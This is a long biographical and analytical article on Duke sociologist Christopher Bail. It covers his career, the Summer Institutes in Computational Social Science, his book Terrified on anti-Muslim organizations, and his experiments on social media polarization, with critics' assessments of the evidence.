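# Christopher Bail: career, books and research on polarization and generative AI

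## Career, posts and the institutions he helped found

Christopher Bail is a sociologist at Duke University who studies political conflict and the media people use to conduct it. He is the sole author of two books: *Terrified* (2015), about how anti-Muslim organizations gained influence in American public life after the September 11 attacks, and *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021), about the distorted picture social media users get of their political opponents. Since about 2022, much of his research has dealt with generative AI. He also co-founded Duke's Polarization Lab and the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science (SICSS), a network of free training courses for early-career researchers.

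Computational social science is the study of human behavior with large digital data sets, machine learning, online experiments and simulation. Bail, for example, has used a computer to compare press releases with many thousands of newspaper articles, and has paid Twitter users to follow an unfamiliar account for a month, surveying them before and afterwards.

His main subject, polarization, has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Issue polarization is growing distance between the policy opinions of opposing political groups, as when Republicans and Democrats move further apart on immigration. Affective polarization is growing dislike between members of those groups, whatever their policy opinions. Either can rise while the other stays flat, so an experiment that makes people like their opponents more may leave their views on policy where they were. Scholars also disagree about how far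 Americans' opinions have polarized at all. "Some people aren't convinced that it has been happening," the communication scholar Yphtach Lelkes remarked in the Annenberg School for Communication's *How Ideologically Divided is the American Public?* (Lelkes co-founded the Polarization Research Lab, which is separate from Duke's lab despite the name.)

### Education and posts

Bail spent part of his childhood in Brazzaville, in the Republic of the Congo, as the country approached civil collapse, and he says in Duke Magazine's *Unsocial Media* that "the social scientist in me was born then." According to a 2015 CV, Duke University's *Christopher A. Bail*, he earned a bachelor's degree in government and French at Bowdoin College in 2002 and began doctoral study in sociology at Harvard in 2003, spending time as a visiting scholar in Paris in 2005 and at the London School of Economics in 2008.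 His early research was about Europe, including a 2008 article in the *American Sociological Review* that compared the distinctions European societies draw between themselves and immigrants.

Harvard awarded Bail his doctorate in May 2011. Michèle Lamont, a sociologist of culture who had already written with him, chaired his committee. The other members were Orlando Patterson, Jocelyn Viterna, Mary C. Waters and William Julius Wilson, according to Harvard University's *Christopher Andrew Bail*. His thesis, on fringe movements, emotions and Islam between 2001 and 2008, grew into *Terrified*. This background did not obviously prepare him for work with machine learning. The network scientist Duncan Watts told Duke Magazine that Harvard's sociology department was not traditionally very technical and that Bail taught himself much of his data science.

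From 2011 to 2013 Bail held a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation scholarship in health policy at the University of Michigan. He then spent two years as an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill before moving to Duke at the same rank in 2015. During these years he began studying how groups that campaign on autism or organ donation win attention on social media.

Duke made him a full professor of sociology and of public policy in 2019 and added appointments in political science in 2022 and computer science in 2024, according to his Duke profile, *Christopher Andrew Bail*. He also directs Duke's Society-Centered AI Initiative.

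Two fellowships paid for the research that led to Bail's second book, or for work close to it. In 2017 he was one of 35 people named Andrew Carnegie Fellows, who could each receive up to $200,000, according to the Associated Press's *35 scholars, journalists, authors win Carnegie fellowships* (2017). His project, listed in Carnegie Corporation's *Christopher A. Bail*, was about ways to counter extremist narratives on social media. In 2018 he received a Guggenheim Fellowship, which supported him for six months. By then he had turned from extremists to ordinary partisans. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Christopher A. Bail* describes his plan for a book based on a large field experiment on Twitter, text analysis, and in-depth interviews with hundreds of Republicans and Democrats. A field experiment randomly assigns people to different conditions in their ordinary surroundings, in this case their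 own Twitter feeds. This one was meant to disrupt echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold. The book was published in 2021 as *Breaking the Social Media Prism*.

### The Polarization Lab

The same experiment gave rise to the Polarization Lab. The lab dates from April 2018, when Duke's provost awarded a multiyear grant to a group of that name. Its members were Bail, Katherine Heller, Sunshine Hillygus, James Moody, Guillermo Sapiro and Alexander Volfovsky, who came from sociology, political science, statistics and engineering. The group's original purpose was narrower and more practical than the lab's later work. According to Duke Today's *New Grants Will Advance Collaborative Research by 11 Groups of Duke Faculty* (2018), it planned to build an app that any American could use to adjust the ideological slant of their online network, and so reduce partisan conflict over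 race, religion and citizenship.

That plan assumed that breaking up echo chambers would help. The lab's own Twitter experiment soon cast doubt on this when it found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization. The researchers later released tools for social media users, and more than 10,000 people tried them in the first month, according to Duke University's *For Duke Researchers, Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest*. That figure doesn't show whether the tools changed anyone's mind.

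Duke's accounts differ on who founded the lab. The one just cited names only Bail. Duke University's *Seed Funding Helps Duke Research Collaborations Flourish* names Bail, Hillygus and Volfovsky as founders and co-directors, and Bail's profile calls him a co-founder. The 2018 grant fits the account of three founders better, since Bail led the application but Hillygus and Volfovsky were on it from the start. Duke Magazine also describes the three as running the lab together. Hillygus is a political scientist who studies public opinion, and Volfovsky is a statistician who works on causal inference and networks.

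The lab has had 25 to 30 members, including students, and its newer grants reflect a turn toward AI. The largest, $4 million from the Minerva Research Initiative of the U.S. Army Research Office, funds research on how generative AI affects public trust. The John Templeton Foundation supports a 2022–2028 project, led by Bail with Hillygus as co-investigator, on whether AI agents can make people more open-minded and help them discuss social problems productively. Such studies rely on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.

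### The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science

Bail told Duke Magazine that SICSS matters more in his career than his book or his research. He founded it in 2017 with Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton. According to the magazine, only four or five places then taught computational social science. Social scientists had questions about the new digital records but seldom had the programming skills to work with them, while computer scientists could process the data but had little training in theories of social behavior.

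The first institute took place at Princeton, and later ones have kept its format. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty spend the first week on lectures and group exercises covering research ethics, data collection, text analysis and digital surveys, and the second week on their own research projects. Princeton University's *Summer institute advances social science in the digital age* (2019) describes one exercise in which participants compared two methods of text analysis by looking for links between Donald Trump's tweets and his approval ratings.

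Bail devised a procedure he called "research speed dating" to form the project teams. Participants make a shared list of research interests, and each marks the ones that appeal to them. A clustering program then sorts people into groups with the most similar interests, and later into groups with the most different ones. Each group talks for half an hour and proposes topics, then everyone signs up for the project they like best. In 2019, a political scientist, an economist and a legal scholar from three countries formed a team this way to study whether Airbnb users behaved differently after the company adopted an anti-discrimination policy.

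From the start, more people wanted to attend than there were places. Salganik and Bail streamed the lectures, and in 2018 alumni of the first institute opened seven partner sites, where participants watched together and sent in questions. Most of the growth since then has come from partner sites. SICSS's *Host a Partner Location* lists fairly light conditions: training must be free to participants, any new teaching materials must be open for others to use, and the organizers must include a SICSS alumnus and a faculty member or senior employee of the host institution. An in-person site costs at least about $11,000, and most hosts raise the money themselves. Some also cover participants' travel and lodging. Organizers can teach the common curriculum or write their own. Naniette Coleman, a sociologist who had been one of three Black participants at her first institute, used that freedom to found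 a site at Howard University focused on anti-Black racism and inequity.

The figure of "more than 50" locations often given for SICSS is the total number of places that have hosted an institute since 2017, not the number in any one year. A yearly count from the SICSS list of locations shows that the network grew from one site in 2017 to eight in 2018 and 12 in 2019, fell to nine in 2020, when the pandemic moved the institutes online, and peaked at 32 in 2022. Since then it has had 24 to 29 sites a year, with 26 listed for 2026. They include Stanford, Rotterdam, Karachi and Ouagadougou.

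Salganik has withdrawn from the leadership. He and Bail ran the main site together in the early years, but by the summer of 2022 Bail was organizing it alone, while alumni ran 31 partner sites, according to SICSS's *Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science 2022 Post-mortem* (2022). Bail still writes the network's announcements on behalf of its advisory board.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether SICSS improves its participants' research or careers. The organizers candidly review their own work each year. In *Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science 2018 Post-mortem* (2018), Bail and Salganik reported that participants rarely had time to finish the group exercises, that some project teams got stuck because members from different disciplines did not understand one another, and that the system of small research grants had taken up more attention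 than it deserved. They collected suggestions from participants every afternoon and answered them the next morning. Such reviews help organizers improve the course, but without a comparison group they can't establish its effect on participants.

SICSS has trained more than 3,100 people from over 700 institutions. Some projects have been published in academic journals, and alumni now teach at universities such as MIT and Oxford. It is hard to tell how much the course contributed to their success, because admission was selective. In 2018, Bail and Salganik each read every application to the Duke site and ranked a top 30 before comparing lists. People chosen this way might well have succeeded without the course. Measuring its effect would require following similar applicants who were not admitted.

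Since 2024 the network has also focused on polarization. A $260,000 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a different body from the John Templeton Foundation, paid for 11 workshops on the subject in 2024 and 2025. The successor project, "Tech for Open Minds", runs from September 2025 to August 2028 with $1,313,397 from the same foundation, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Tech for Open Minds*. It supports 11 institutes a year, an annual conference at Duke and a free curriculum on how social media and AI affect polarization, open-mindedness and intellectual humility. The first conference took place on April 2, 2026. All 11 sites funded that year, listed in SICSS's *Tech for Open Minds*, were outside the United States, among them Nairobi, Bogotá, Istanbul and Poznań. They were deliberately chosen because most research on polarization concerns America's two parties,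 and its findings may not carry over to countries with many parties or with old ethnic and religious divisions.

The arrangement is slightly at odds with the network's own rules, under which funders "will have no impact on content." *Call for Applications* (Bail, 2026) required hosts who want Tech for Open Minds money in 2027 to explain how their curriculum, speakers and research projects would serve the initiative's mission. The foundation therefore affects which subjects the funded sites teach, though it does not decide what anyone concludes. The initiative is now a primary way to get program money from SICSS, but hosts who fund their own sites can still teach other subjects.

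### Outside funding and consulting

Public agencies and foundations, including the National Science Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation, have paid for most of Bail's research. He also has financial and professional ties to the industry he studies. Facebook awarded him a grant to research affective polarization on its platform, which his Duke University profile lists as running from 2019 to 2027. Google and Twitter have given money to the Polarization Lab. After *Breaking the Social Media Prism* came out in 2021, he began consulting for social media companies, and for non-profit groups and governments that wanted to apply his findings. He is also an affiliated expert of Analysis Group, a consulting firm, and has served as an expert witness in litigation over a major social media company. Analysis Group's profile of him, *Christopher A. Bail*, does not name the company or the side that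 hired him.

Bail told Duke Magazine that researchers who study Facebook from the inside can do so only on the company's terms, and that he thought the resulting studies would inevitably clear it of blame. He proposed building social networks that researchers control, and the Polarization Lab has been developing a platform on which any researcher could set one up and run experiments.

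## Text analysis of anti-Muslim organizations in "Terrified"

After September 11, 2001, most of the American organizations that issued statements about Islam described Muslims as peaceful fellow citizens. A few small groups described Islam as inherently violent, and newspapers and television channels gave those groups most of the attention. Bail tried to explain why in his dissertation, then in *The Fringe Effect* (2012), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, and at greater length in *Terrified* (2015). (Duke University's list of his publications dates the book December 2014.)

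The polls don't fit well with the explanation that the attacks turned Americans against Muslims and that this hostility brought anti-Muslim groups into the news. The management scholar Mary-Hunter McDonnell, in a review excerpted in Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), highlights Bail's evidence that American attitudes toward Muslims became more positive just after the attacks. But the legal scholar Aziz Huq, in Boston Review's *Terrified*, writes that the polls showed hostility rising sharply at first, soon fading, and returning four or five years later. The two reviewers disagree about the first months, but neither describes a lasting rise in hostility that could explain the groups' news coverage.

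Sociologists had another explanation, called resonance, in which an organization changes a culture when its message fits themes that are already popular. Bail objected that this idea came mostly from studies of famous, successful campaigns. Contexts' *Terrified* summarizes his argument that many forgotten organizations had tried the same strategy and failed. A researcher who studies only successful organizations also can't tell whether sounding mainstream caused their success or resulted from it. Bail therefore set out to study the whole field, including obscure organizations.

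### Matching press releases to the news

Bail and his research assistants collected press releases about Muslims from nonprofit organizations trying to shape public discussion of Islam. The 2012 article used 1,084 releases from 120 organizations.

The team then sorted the releases by their message. Bail described five categories to the journalist Paul Rosenberg in *This Is How Fox News Spreads Hate* (2015):

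- Universalist: no religion endorses terrorism, and Muslims, as the main victims of groups like al-Qaeda, deserve protection.
- Hearts and minds: most Muslims are good, and the country should help them against an extremist minority.
- Blurring: Muslims and non-Muslims are much alike and stand together against terrorists.
- Muslim empowerment: Islam has a less violent history than Judaism or Christianity. Few releases took this line.
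- Anti-Muslim: any Muslim may become a violent extremist, because the religion itself calls for violence.

Bail classified organizations by how common their messages were, not by their size or respectability. He called an organization "mainstream" if many others put out the same messages and "fringe" if few others shared its message. The mainstream messages were mostly favorable to Muslims both before and after the attacks. The team also coded the releases for emotion, particularly displays of fear and anger.

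To find out which releases influenced the news, Bail adapted plagiarism-detection software to find language they shared with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008. The sources were *The New York Times*, *The Washington Times*, *USA Today*, CNN, CBS and Fox News, a mix that made it less likely that one outlet's slant had produced the result. The researchers could read the matched text to check what kind of influence a release had. Counting how often journalists named an organization would have been simpler, but it would not have distinguished stories that adopted the group's view from stories that attacked it. The method still misses some influence, since a reporter can take an idea from a telephone call and reword it.

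The anti-Muslim groups dominated the coverage, and Bail attributed their success to the fear and anger in their releases. According to Huq, two stood out in the first two years after the attacks: the Middle East Forum, founded by the historian Daniel Pipes, and the Center for Security Policy, founded by Frank Gaffney. Neither was rich; in 2001 the forum reported a budget of $302,285 and the center $887,873.

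For the book, Bail added legislative debates, social media messages and many more news stories, and he interviewed leaders of the organizations, according to the publisher's description on the Social Science Research Council's website. He also studied the groups' fundraising and their ties to more powerful organizations.

### How attention turned into influence

Bail argues that after a crisis, frightened people look for information that matches their feelings, and journalists do too, so angry speakers get more airtime than calm ones. This coverage makes a small group seem to have many supporters. Mainstream organizations then feel they have to answer it, and angry responses give it still more publicity. Bail calls this the "rip tide" because the harder the organizations swim, the further out they are pulled.

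None of the organizations can see the whole field, so they rely on the media to learn which ones matter. In the opening chapter, quoted in New Savanna's *Terrified* (2015), Bail argues that the media's distorted picture of the field eventually becomes accurate, as fringe groups use their publicity to gain contacts and money while their opponents quarrel over how to respond.

The accusation that Muslim extremists had infiltrated the White House followed this course. Muslim organizations had good access to the Republican Party before the September 11 attacks. Bail told Rosenberg that Muslims had voted for George W. Bush by three to one in 2000, and that their organizations had met privately with Bush and Dick Cheney. In the early 2000s Gaffney attacked the White House for meeting with such organizations and for employing a Muslim civil servant. Huq calls Gaffney's attacks baseless, but *The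 New York Times* treated them respectfully and the CBS program *60 Minutes* ran a long segment on the supposed infiltration.

Until then, Muslim organizations had mostly answered their critics with careful explanations of the Koran. This accusation and others like it angered them, and the media covered their anger. The media paid much less attention when they condemned terrorism, which one leader in the book says he did so often that he could "do it in his sleep." Audiences who saw the anger but not the condemnations had more reason to believe that these organizations secretly sympathized with terrorists.

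The Muslim organizations also began to disagree among themselves. Some members thought that staying silent would let the fringe define Islam for the American public, while others thought that a reply would only make the fringe more prominent. Bail told Duke Today (2016) that many also felt that condemning terrorism would mean accepting responsibility for it. He regards this as a dilemma and offers no easy solution. The disagreement then seemed to confirm what the anti-Muslim groups had been alleging.

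The anti-Muslim groups formed ties with established conservative organizations such as the American Enterprise Institute, and people took them for experts on Islam because they appeared on television so often. Thousands of New York police officers watched videos that anti-Muslim organizations had made. Huq complains that the book leaves open whether the groups knowingly exploited the media's bias. Bail was more definite about a later stage, telling Rosenberg that the groups had "very carefully orchestrated" the disguising of their fringe origins.

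Some of the best evidence of their political influence comes from state legislatures. Several of the groups had drafted model bills against Sharia, or Islamic law. Bail used his software to compare these drafts with state lawmakers' bills and found that the lawmakers had borrowed heavily. During the 2012 election, three candidates for the Republican presidential nomination signed a pledge against the use of Islamic law in American courts. Gaffney's center had written the pledge with ACT! for America, a grassroots group founded in 2004.

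### What the evidence can establish

The text matching shows whose language reached the news. Bail included organizations that failed, so he could also compare them with those that succeeded, which studies of single campaigns can't do. The role of emotion is less certain because fear and anger weren't randomly assigned to press releases. The angry releases may have attracted reporters for some other reason, such as the novelty of their claims.

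It is even less certain that media coverage brought the organizations contacts and money. "I'm not saying the media had a direct role in facilitating these connections," Bail said of links such as shared board members, in a United Press International story. The Middle East Forum, one of the groups he had studied, reposted the story as *Study News Stories Aid Anti-Muslim Groups*.

The design also cannot show that the coverage changed what Americans believed. People who repeat a group's message online may already have agreed with it, so Contexts goes too far in describing Bail's Facebook and Twitter data as a direct measure of the groups' influence on the public. Bail claimed only "suggestive evidence" of influence outside the public sphere, and told Rosenberg that nobody had yet traced a message from social media into a person's private thoughts. He later studied the problem with experiments,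 beginning with the one on Twitter.

The organizations' effect on behavior is also uncertain. Huq reports that vandalism of mosques and legal challenges to new ones more than tripled between 2010 and 2012. He thinks it plausible that the groups' respectability contributed to discrimination against Muslims, but says firm evidence is lacking and suggests that Bail could have used his data to look for it. Bail believed that the mosque protests would not have happened on the same scale without these organizations, though he did not claim that they had caused every protest.

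### Awards and criticism

*Terrified* won the 2016 Distinguished Book Award from the American Sociological Association's sociology of religion section. It also won a 2015 prize from the Association for Research on Nonprofit Organizations and Voluntary Action and received an honorable mention for the 2016 Charles Tilly book award, according to the library service Hoopla. The book led to an invitation for Bail to address the 2016 Democratic National Convention, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Christopher Bail*.

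McDonnell praised the book for showing how cultures change after a crisis. Huq was impressed by the measurements and thought they weakened a classic defense of free speech, that truth wins out in an open "marketplace of ideas". But he doubted that media bias could explain so much. If passion were enough to win coverage, he wrote, many more conspiracy theories would have become mainstream. Bail's theory, however, also requires a major crisis and, later, powerful allies.

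That answer addresses only part of Huq's next objection, which is about timing. Cable news was already sensational in the 1990s, and Islamist militants bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, yet Gaffney's center made little headway. Bail can reply that no event of that decade disrupted American life as the 2001 attacks did. It is less clear why ACT! and another new group, the Society of Americans for National Existence, took off in 2004 and 2005, years after the shock. In Bail's account, established fringe groups can build up their own organizations and media, which might have made it easier for newcomers, but Huq still found the timing puzzling.

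Huq also thought Bail underrated the role of money. Seven right-leaning foundations gave $42.6 million to anti-Muslim groups between 2001 and 2011. In 2008 one donor organization paid to send a DVD about radical Islam to 28 million voters in swing states. Comparing press releases with news stories would not detect this kind of influence. The groups' small budgets in 2001 support Bail's view that attention came before money. The total for the decade doesn't show which came first, but it suggests that money did much to keep the groups influential once they were known.

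Party politics is a more serious gap in Bail's account. Anti-Muslim ideas found their audience mainly on the right, and no Democrat signed the 2012 pledge. Bail describes the groups' alliances with conservative organizations, but journalists' general preference for angry speakers doesn't explain why conservatives were the ones who responded, especially when so many Muslims had recently voted Republican. Huq's last suggestion is that economic trouble and distrust of the established parties helped the groups, as they had helped the far right in Europe. That fits the later years better than the start, since the groups were dominating coverage well before the 2008 financial crisis.

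Pipes, whose organization Bail called fringe, argued in Middle East Forum's *Academic Malfeasance* that Bail had mixed up the fringe and the mainstream, because the supposed fringe groups were ordinary conservative organizations whose staff testified before Congress and served in Republican administrations. But Bail had already acknowledged that they had acquired such standing in his subtitle, *How Anti-Muslim Fringe Organizations Became Mainstream*. Pipes also pointed out that 37% of Americans call themselves conservative, but a person can be conservative without thinking that every Muslim is a potential extremist. He has a better case against the word "fringe", because Bail counted organizations, and an opinion that few organizations express may still be common among voters.

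Pipes also claimed that the Muslim groups Bail called mainstream were really Islamist, and noted that the FBI had cut ties with one of them, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, in 2009. Bail told Rosenberg that there was no evidence of extremism among the large Muslim organizations listed as unindicted co-conspirators in the trial of the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity. He traced the list to a memo by one obscure member of the Muslim Brotherhood. This dispute matters more for whether the media treated Muslim organizations fairly than for the text analysis, in which Bail classified groups by their public messages.

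### Advocacy groups on Facebook

Bail next asked whether emotion also helps messages spread for causes unrelated to terrorism. In 2016 and 2017 he published several studies of advocacy organizations on social media, including groups concerned with autism and organ donation. For the autism study, he built a Facebook application to collect data and tested whether emotional exchanges between organizations and users predicted how far posts spread. In a 2017 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Bail and his co-authors argued that public discussion alternates between rational and emotional styles, so the effect of an emotional appeal depends partly on the kind of conversation already under way.

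## Experiments and interviews with social media users

Text matching couldn't show how political messages affect opinions, so Bail had to control what people saw. In October 2017, he and nine colleagues began an experiment on Twitter to test the popular idea that showing people what the other side thinks reduces polarization.

### Paying partisans to read their opponents

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Each received $11 for giving a Twitter name and answering a ten-minute survey. A week later, the researchers chose some of them at random and offered another $11 to follow a bot, or automated account, that would repost 24 messages a day for a month. The researchers assigned Democrats a conservative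 bot and Republicans a liberal one, but didn't tell them what the messages would be.

Bail and colleagues found accounts for the bots to repost by listing everyone that 563 elected officials and presidential candidates followed on Twitter. They removed government agencies, foreign accounts and accounts that few of the politicians followed, which left 4,176, including politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups. They placed these on a scale from liberal to conservative, assuming that people tend to follow accounts they agree with. Each bot reposted a random sample of posts from accounts on one side of the scale.

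Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the bot's messages. For example, they were asked to name an animal whose picture the bot had posted twice a day and then deleted. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted it.

The researchers measured opinions before and after by asking people to rate ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who didn't (p = 0.008). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.21. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.45).

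These averages include people who turned the offer down. The estimated effect was 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the bot all month, and 0.60 for the 53 who answered every weekly question correctly. The estimates grow mainly because the method attributes the same overall difference to fewer people, so they don't show that closer reading had a larger effect. The 0.60 figure also depends on the assumption that the bot had no effect on anyone who read it less carefully. The 0.12 figure is more reliable but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

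Bail has since described the result more strongly, writing in *Breaking the Social Media Prism*, a summary of his book of that name, that nobody became more moderate and many people became more extreme. An average can't show that, since some participants may have become more moderate while others moved further the opposite way. The result also concerns issue polarization, so it doesn't show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more.

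The bots reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, and participants did not converse with them. The researchers acknowledged that hostility to elites might have made the reaction worse. Steven Hill, a former policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, pressed this objection in *World Wide Weapon* (2021), a hostile review of the book. He compared sending people messages from Nancy Pelosi or Breitbart News to waving a red flag at a bull. The experiment is therefore evidence against a feed full of the other party's leading voices, but it did not test what happens when ordinary Democrats and Republicans talk. The researchers also could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of racial minorities.

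Psychologists call it a backfire effect when an opposing message strengthens the belief it challenges. The 2018 article cited two earlier studies that had failed to reproduce this effect with corrections of factual errors. Those failures don't refute Bail's result, because his experiment used a month of partisan messages instead, but they are a reason not to treat backfire as people's normal response to disagreement.

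In a later, more closely comparable experiment, run around the 2020 election, academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, cut by about a third the posts that some 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the change had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party. This supports Bail's view that echo chambers explain little, at least over a few months. It does not support the backfire effect, although the change to users' feeds was milder than following a bot.

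### The argument of "Breaking the Social Media Prism"

The Twitter experiment could not show why Republicans had moved to the right. Bail offered an explanation to Duke Today in 2021. He said people use social media more to develop identities that give them a sense of self-worth than to weigh information, so they take an opposing view as an attack on who they are.

The book extends this idea into an account of how social media misleads its users. People present versions of themselves online, watch how others react and keep the versions that win approval. A small number of extremists gain status by attacking the other side. Moderates have little to gain from joining in and risk abuse, so they go quiet. The remaining posts make each party look more extreme than it is, which social scientists call false polarization. As a result, people dislike their opponents more. Bail compares social media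 to a prism because it distorts what users see of themselves and each other, although they treat it as a mirror.

Of Bail's arguments, only his rejection of echo chambers is based on the Twitter experiment. He studied the behavior of extremists and moderates largely through long interviews, which he compared with the same people's online behavior. One was with Dave Kelly, a moderate Republican who worried about climate change and had little enthusiasm for Donald Trump. After a month of following the liberal bot, Kelly was repeating conspiracy theories about climate change and defending Trump. Jamie Laplace, a mild-mannered medical assistant with strong liberal views, lived in a very conservative area and had lost friends over politics. He spent his evenings taunting prominent conservatives online, which brought him likes and new followers. Sara Rendon, a moderate conservative, once defended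 her husband's right to own a gun. Someone replied that they hoped her children would find the gun and shoot her, and she largely withdrew from social media.

These cases show how the process might work, but not how common it is. Kelly might have changed his views that month without the bot. In a survey of 15,000 people described in PsyPost's *Algorithms and outrage*, respondents who would take risks to gain status reported more hostile behavior online, as Bail would expect. But they were also the most likely to be aggressive face to face, and online and offline hostility were strongly related, so mild-mannered trolls like Laplace may be exceptions.

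Bail drew mainly on other people's research for his account of false polarization. Bail (2021) describes an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in which students preferred whichever welfare policy they were told their party supported, whether it was generous or strict. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found that Americans thought the parties were about twice as far apart as they really were. Meanwhile, dislike between the parties had grown. In 1960, about 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party, and by 2018 nearly half of each party did.

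Bail acknowledges that false polarization is older than social media, citing research by Adam Enders and Miles Armaly showing that it grew by nearly 20% over the four decades after 1970. His claim that social media sent it into "hyperdrive" has weaker support. It rests partly on a study of ten countries in which reading news online was usually the strongest predictor of false polarization, but people who already misjudge their opponents may seek out more online news.

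The figure for how much extremists post has also increased in later accounts. The book cites the Pew Research Center's finding that 6% of American Twitter users wrote 73% of tweets about politics, which is enough to support Bail's argument. His summary of the book puts the share at more than three-quarters, and according to Duke Magazine, he attributes 98% of all content on Twitter to a small group of angry people.

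In *Dans le miroir des réseaux sociaux*, the political scientist Simon Chauchard (2021) admires the data but finds Bail's division of users into extremists and moderates too simple. He also objects that the evidence comes almost entirely from Twitter in the United States, and that Bail leaves out the Republican Party's move to the right and the influence of Fox News. Leaving out Fox News matters for the book's claim about causes, because conservative television might explain why Republicans reacted to the bots and Democrats didn't, whereas a desire for status is presumably common to both.

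Hill's main complaint was that the extremists in Bail's book weren't extreme. The worst offender, "Ray", is polite in person and posts obscene pictures of Democratic leaders at night. The men arrested for plotting to kidnap the governor of Michigan in 2020 used private Facebook groups, which the book barely mentions. Bail was studying a different problem, the effect of social media on ordinary partisans. But he is too quick to reassure readers about radicalization. He estimates that algorithms radicalize fewer than 2% of users, perhaps only one in 100,000. Hill puts the number of American Twitter users at 68.7 million, so that could mean anything from about 700 people to well over a million, and a few hundred could commit a great deal of violence.

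### Russian accounts

Bail was also skeptical that foreign propaganda had changed many minds. In January 2020, he and his colleagues published a study of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization whose staff posed as Americans online. They matched survey data on 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter in late 2017 with Twitter's records of the agency's accounts, which had not yet been publicly identified when the surveys took place. They found no evidence that interacting with the accounts substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behavior over a month.

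Exposure to the Russian accounts was not randomly assigned. The accounts mostly reached people who were already polarized, which may explain why they had so little effect but also makes the effect hard to measure. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this problem. It also cites a working paper that found changes in how often people contacted by the agency tweeted and in what tone, though that finding is only a correlation.

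The study also began almost a year after the 2016 election, so it could not measure any effect on the vote. Hill argues that even 1% of American Twitter users is more than 650,000 people, while about 70,000 votes in three states decided the election. He adds that propaganda might discourage people from voting, or inspire supporters to persuade others, without changing anyone's opinions. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the 2016 campaign itself and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Their study largely answers the timing objection, although it too is observational and covers only Twitter.

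### Anonymous conversations between strangers

The bots may have failed because they reposted elites, so the Polarization Lab built a mobile app called DiscussIt to test whether ordinary people would do better. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*. In early 2020, the researchers invited Democrats and Republicans from a YouGov survey panel to test what looked like an ordinary new app, without mentioning politics. Each user received a gender-neutral pseudonym and a partner who, unknown to them, came from the other party. The pairs had a week to discuss immigration or gun control, and each user had to write 14 thoughtful replies to be paid. A control group wrote an essay on the same subject. Several days later, everyone answered an apparently unrelated health survey that repeated the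 original political questions.

The analysis covered 1,419 people. Those who completed at least ten exchanges became less polarized than the essay writers by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of 21 questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41). The effect was 0.19 for policy opinions and 0.14 for feelings about the parties, but only the interval for party feelings included zero. The estimated effect was much larger for Republicans (0.38) than for Democrats (0.09), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

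The app also varied what people learned about their partner. The effect was about 0.25 both when the app correctly showed the partner's party and when it falsely showed that the partner shared the user's party. With no party label, the effect was 0.15 and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a label helps people connect the conversation with their stereotypes of a party, but the groups were too small to compare the effects precisely.

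The experiment made Bail cautiously optimistic about anonymity. Hill replied that anonymous forums such as 4chan are full of abuse. The experiment can't settle this dispute, because no group chatted under real names. It also can't show that ordinary people succeed where elites fail, because the conversations, unlike the bots, were private, ran in both directions and stayed on one subject. People whose partners were more civil tended to moderate more, but the researchers did not control civility.

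The sample was also unusual, since participants were 52 years old on average and willing to install an unknown app to talk to strangers. In 2025 Lacko and Prošek reanalyzed the data of Combs and colleagues and reproduced the published numbers. But when they used Bayesian methods, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, only two of the results favored an effect. The experiment is promising but not strong evidence by itself.

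Other researchers have had similar but limited results. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that text chats worked in Britain, though less well when the partners disagreed. A public version of that platform drew more than 300,000 visits before the 2021 Dutch election, but visitors stayed only three minutes on average. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired political opponents for video calls. Describing a perfect day to each other made people like the other party much more, but the effect faded over the following months. Discussing their political disagreements had no effect.

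### How much is the platforms' fault?

Bail told Duke Today that platforms deserve much of the blame for American tribalism but that users' behavior is its main cause. Experiments with feeds test that claim by changing what a platform shows while the users stay the same.

The 2020 election studies seemed to support Bail's position. For three months, the researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarized. More targeted changes have had clearer effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that used a large language model to find posts expressing hostility toward the other party and move them up or down people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). According to The Decoder's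 *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers tested it on 1,256 Americans and found that the ranking affected how hostile they felt. The change was about two points on a 100-point scale.

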